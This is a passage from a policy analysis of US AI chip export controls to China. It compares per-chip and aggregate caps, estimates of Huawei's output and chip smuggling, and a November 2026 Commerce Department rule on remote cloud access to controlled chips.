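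| Proposal | Limit on each chip | Limit on China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar's letter | Slightly above the best Chinese chip made at scale | 10% of the US total |
| SCALE Act | 110% of the best qualifying Chinese chip | 5%, including other listed countries |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Equal to the latest widely available Chinese chip | About 11% to 12.5% |

The last figures come from their suggested American advantage of eight or nine to one. They estimate the current advantage at between nine and 12 to one, so their target would allow some sales without greatly changing the balance.

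A cap of this kind rises with American computing power, so it does not need regular revision. If that power triples each year and the United States keeps a ten-to-one advantage, China reaches any given total about two years after the United States. The January rule's two-to-one ratio, applied to all chips, would cut the delay to less than eight months.

### How an error in Huawei's output changes the allowance

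A total cap requires officials to know how many chips China has. For 2025, the Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The difference matters because the allowance is whatever remains under the cap:

Permitted sales = cap × American total − China's own chips

Moolenaar's letter says American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips that year. Treating all chips as equal and ignoring older stock gives these allowances:

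| Cap | Huawei made 200,000 | Huawei made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (1.4 million chips) | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 5% (700,000 chips) | 500,000 | None |

Every Huawei chip that officials fail to count raises the allowance by one, so using the lower estimate would let in at least 500,000 extra chips under either cap. Undercounting matters proportionally more under a tighter cap, because the error can determine whether any sales are allowed at all.

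Huawei's chips are slower, so chip counts exaggerate its share, but weighting by TPP gives a similar pattern. McGuire estimated that 800,000 Huawei chips equal 5% of Nvidia's 2025 output, so 200,000 would equal about 1.25%. If Nvidia's output stands in for the American total, a 10% cap would allow sales equal to 5% of that total with 800,000 Huawei chips, or 8.75% with 200,000. A 5% cap would allow no sales in the first case and 3.75% in the second. Moolenaar's total of 14 million is also uncertain. It looks high compared with Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million Hopper chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, although that count excludes Nvidia's newer chips and other companies' products.

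Estimates for Huawei differ partly because they count different things. The Commerce Department's projection covered chips that Huawei could make in China, while other counts can include chips with dies from TSMC. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays a Bloomberg report, implies about 300,000 of the 910C model alone in 2025, and each 910C contains two dies. According to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, the research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips. IDC also found that other Chinese companies shipped about 840,000, so leaving them out would be a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong estimate for Huawei.

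The existing stock is just as uncertain. An American advantage of 12 to one puts China at 8% of the American total, and nine to one puts it at 11%. Moolenaar's 10% cap falls between these figures, so officials could not tell whether to allow sales or stop them. IFP's estimate of five to one, which covered only AI supercomputers, would put China at twice the cap. At any of these ratios, China is already above the SCALE Act's 5%, so officials would presume denial from the first day.

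Phillips-Robins and Tan's own target has the same weakness. With a goal of eight to one, China could add computing power equal to 1.4% of the American total if the true ratio is nine to one, but 4.2% if it is 12 to one. They acknowledge the problem and criticise Moolenaar's yearly assessment for making it worse. They argue that intelligence agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one wrong estimate would govern a full year of orders for chips that last several years. They advise deciding in advance which mistake would be worse and setting the ratio accordingly.

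### Why chip quality is easier to measure

A limit on each chip's quality avoids most of this uncertainty. An American laboratory can buy a Huawei chip and test it, and the result is the same whether Huawei made 200,000 or 800,000. If the 910C qualified under the SCALE Act, its TPP of about 12,000 would set the limit at 13,200. That would exclude the H200, which has 32% more processing power than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. The bill does not explain how to combine the measures, but if the limit applied to each one separately, it would also exclude the H20, whose memory bandwidth is about 25% higher than the 910C's.

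Paper specifications can still be misleading. The 910C has 76% of the H100's TPP but, in DeepSeek's experience, only 60% of the H100's performance. An Nvidia chip with a TPP of 13,200 would therefore outperform the 910C by nearly 40%. A limit based on tests of real AI workloads would be fairer but easier to dispute.

The number of chips supplied affects the quality limit only through the 25% test. IDC's figures put the Chinese market at about 4 million chips in 2025, of which Huawei supplied 20% across all its models. If Huawei had supplied only 200,000 chips, its share would have been 5%. Both shares are below 25%, so under either estimate no Chinese chip would have qualified that year, and the government would have had to deny every licence.

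If the figure were closer to 25%, a small error could switch the policy from a complete ban to allowing sales of chips with up to 110% of Chinese performance. Officials would also have to decide what counts as one product. Huawei sells many versions of the Ascend 950, and counting each separately could keep them all below 25% even if their combined output was well above it.

Another provision would normally prevent the limit from falling. Huawei's 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so if it replaced the 910C as the reference chip, the limit would otherwise drop from 13,200 to 8,800. The government could lower the limit only by explaining to Congress which specific threat required it. This would give exporters some stability, but if officials set the limit too high in any year, it would normally stay too high.

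### Who gains from a wrong estimate

Phillips-Robins and Tan would ignore prototypes, because otherwise a Chinese company could raise the limit on American exports by building a few exceptional chips. The 25% test serves the same purpose and is hard to fake because meeting it would take about a million working chips, though overstating the output of a real product is easier.

Chinese companies' interests differ. Alibaba and Tencent would gain if US officials overestimated Huawei's best chip, because they could then buy better ones from Nvidia. Nvidia therefore also has a reason to talk up Huawei's chips. Huawei might prefer a low estimate that kept Nvidia out. Under a total cap, Chinese buyers would have the opposite incentive, since every domestic chip US officials know about reduces what the buyers can import. Under the SCALE Act, a buyer would want officials to overestimate the output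 of Huawei's best model and underestimate everything else.

Linking exports to Chinese progress also rewards that progress, because Chinese companies can ask for a better American chip once Huawei makes a better one. Moolenaar would answer that this is the right time to sell, because American chips can then take customers from Huawei without adding much to China's abilities. The bill's stated policy includes crowding Chinese chips out of their home market, but American companies can hardly do that while China's total is limited to 5%, a level it has probably already passed.

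### A limit that Congress would freeze

The SCALE Act had no cosponsors in June, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, and was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview*.

A bill that has moved further in Congress, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, takes the opposite approach. Introduced by a group of Republican and Democratic senators, it would write into law the 2023 limits on TPP and density, along with the memory and interconnect limits that stopped the H20 in April 2025. It would exempt CPUs, which would solve the problem CSET found. The bill would ban exports to China of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for dense chips, which would leave Nvidia little room to design a new chip for China just below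 21,000.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could not change these figures until two years after it had sent Congress a national AI strategy, and it would then need the approval of a committee of several agencies. This would mainly prevent the department from loosening the controls. BIS could apparently still require licences for more chips by adding them to 3A090, because the bill covers anything classified there.

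On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) calls the AI OVERWATCH Act the most important of three bills and reports that it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. If the ceiling stayed at 21,000 TPP for two years and chips kept improving at their recent pace, it would fall from 38% of the best chip's TPP to about 14%. A fixed ceiling would suit a government that wants the largest possible lead, but not one that wants to keep selling China chips 18 months behind the best.

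## Controls on who uses the chips and the November 2026 rule on remote access

Export rules can also depend on who receives a chip and what they will do with it. Such rules can stop a weak chip from going to a weapons laboratory and let a strong one go to a hospital, without using a number as a proxy for AI capability. But applying them requires facts about the buyer that aren't in a chip's data sheet.

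### Names, purposes, customers and locations

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Sellers only have to check a buyer's name, but the government has to work out whom to list. The list fails when a listed organisation buys through an unlisted one. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions accusations that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used intermediaries to buy banned parts. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it soon suspended the change until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, sellers now have to trace a buyer's shareholders as well.

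Military end-use rules require a seller to get a licence if it knows that certain goods will go to a foreign army or help to make weapons. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. This test of purpose suits aircraft parts better than AI chips, because the same cluster can train civilian and military models, and a civilian company can give a finished model to the army without moving any chips.

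Cloud providers rent out computing power and bill by use, so they know more than exporters do about how many chips each customer uses and for how long. To enforce a rule about Chinese users, they would also need to know who ultimately owns each customer and whether it resells the service. The January rule for the H200 already required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers in this way.

Location verification asks nothing about the customer. A trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

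Maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can never seem closer than it is. The government would need trusted computers near every large market, and chip makers would have to protect the keys from theft. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such a mechanism in controlled chips before export. Burga's proposal would instead reward buyers who accept one.

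A location check can show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a company in Beijing is remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

### The gap that remote access opened

Until November 2026, that kind of use was generally legal. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them abroad.

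Chinese companies rented restricted chips from early on. CSIS found that iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) describes a much larger case, in which Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing chips into China.

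Renting made the per-chip threshold almost irrelevant to the customer. A company that rented a B300 got 23.6 times the TPP of an H20, and it did not have to wait for a redesigned chip or build a bigger cluster to make up for weak chips.

Congress began to respond first, when the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, many people saw a gap in BIS's legal powers over cloud services. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected that cloud companies would need to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions. By August the administration was preparing its own rule, according to The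 Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

### How many restricted chips are in China?

Some restricted chips also reached China physically. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up there, not counting compliant chips such as the H20. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial model of the industry, which tracks the production and destination of AI chips. The company says that the countries that make chips and servers have long shipped far more chips than it can find in data centres outside China, and concludes that many of the missing chips are in China.

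The number of chips behind the estimate depends on the chip model. At the 1.3 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.15 million H100s, or about 790,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks, which have the arithmetic speed of two million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* evidently uses one kilowatt per chip. Even the lowest figure in H100 equivalents, 1.15 million, exceeds the 880,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

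*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published in December, provides some supporting evidence. It notes that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap could have innocent explanations. China records the country that made the goods, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies can buy freely.

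The prices are harder to dismiss. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is higher than the average for servers going to the United States. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026.

These statistics support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With eight chips per server and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the servers would draw about 0.29 gigawatts, or a fifth of the estimate. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source. A high price does not prove that a sale was illegal, because servers with licensed chips are expensive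 too.

Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is even roughly right, the limits on direct sales governed only about half of the computing power Chinese companies were using. In an interview for Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Jing Yang of The Information discussed a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures that points to intermediaries besides Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. The trade figures make that claim hard to defend, though the total remains uncertain.

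### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS released its remote access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him within weeks. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an astonished fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

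The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental service, which avoids some of the doubt about BIS's authority over cloud services. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. Officials consider each application individually, with no presumption of refusal.

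The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. So an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one service between two buildings.

The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company to exceed the limit, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. Building American chips into a foreign server does not remove the requirement. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

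The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. But the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so officials would need to know what the customer was using them for.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the final customer is. BIS chose these countries for their higher risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the seller files regular reports. BIS mentions this exemption only for the country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would apparently still need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP of computing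 power to a Chinese company.

BIS also narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that a chip designed in certain countries falls outside the controls, and it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### What 12 million TPP buys

Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives the number that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence:

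| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No limit, because 3A090 does not cover it |

A GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so at most four racks fit within the limit.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 143 days, but would need about seven years to match the estimate for GPT-5. The limit therefore rules out renting a single cluster for one of the largest training runs, but allows smaller models, fine-tuning and a modest service for users.

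As with the 2025 quotas, faster chips do not loosen the limit. The limit will also shrink relative to the largest training runs, which grow about fivefold a year. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after one year a Chinese company could train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 on the same rented chips in 48 days, and after two years in 16 days. BIS may eventually want to lower the limit for that reason.

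### Why the chip threshold still matters

The rule combines an aggregate cap with an end-user control. The cap addresses the objection that buyers can combine many chips. The headquarters test limits the cap to the users that concern the US government, so an American or Japanese customer can rent any number of chips from the same data centre.

However, the rule covers only chips and computers classified under 3A090 or 4A090. Suppose one Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and another rents it 10,000 H20s. The H20s provide more TPP in total (23.7 million, against 15.8 million for the H100s), but only the H100 rental needs a licence, because the rule does not count H20s.

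Nvidia could therefore still design a chip just below the 3A090 limits and sell it in any number to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The cap solves the aggregation problem only for chips that the per-chip threshold already covers, and it counts only TPP, not memory bandwidth.

### Knowledge, separate sites and enforcement

The licence requirement depends on what a seller knows, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a data centre before a customer rents it. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners. The data centre's operator is the easiest party to hold responsible because it measures each customer's use, but even it may not know who a reseller is buying for.

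Dividing the work among unrelated data centres is a harder problem. Ten independent operators could each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese company, which would then have 7,500 without any operator exceeding the limit. If the company connected them for one training run, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked, but the operators might never find out. The company could also serve users without connecting the sites. Only a register of customers across all providers would reveal the total. Morrison Foerster identifies the method of adding up computing power as a key subject for public comments.

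The rule also appears not to cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there are never exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by regulating remote access itself.

BIS has few staff to inspect foreign sites, but it has more influence over a data centre in Malaysia than over one in China, because the Malaysian operator will want Nvidia's next generation of chips and BIS can refuse them. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The legal status of past rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about them "contestable", and operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence.

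### First reactions

Suppliers went further than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Banks suspended loans for related projects, and data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips. By early December, customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

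Some of that business had nothing to do with dangerous AI models, which is the main drawback of a rule that makes suppliers responsible for what they should have known. Patel and colleagues, who support some restrictions on China, had warned shortly before the rule that badly designed restrictions would harm American interests.

In China, Moonshot and Z.ai expected longer waits between models, and Yang said DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than computing power to spend it on. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and run finished models abroad. This arrangement would fit the rule's limits, because a company can spread its users over many small sites much more easily than it can spread a training run. The shift would also increase demand in China for Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, which the cap on foreign data centres does not cover.
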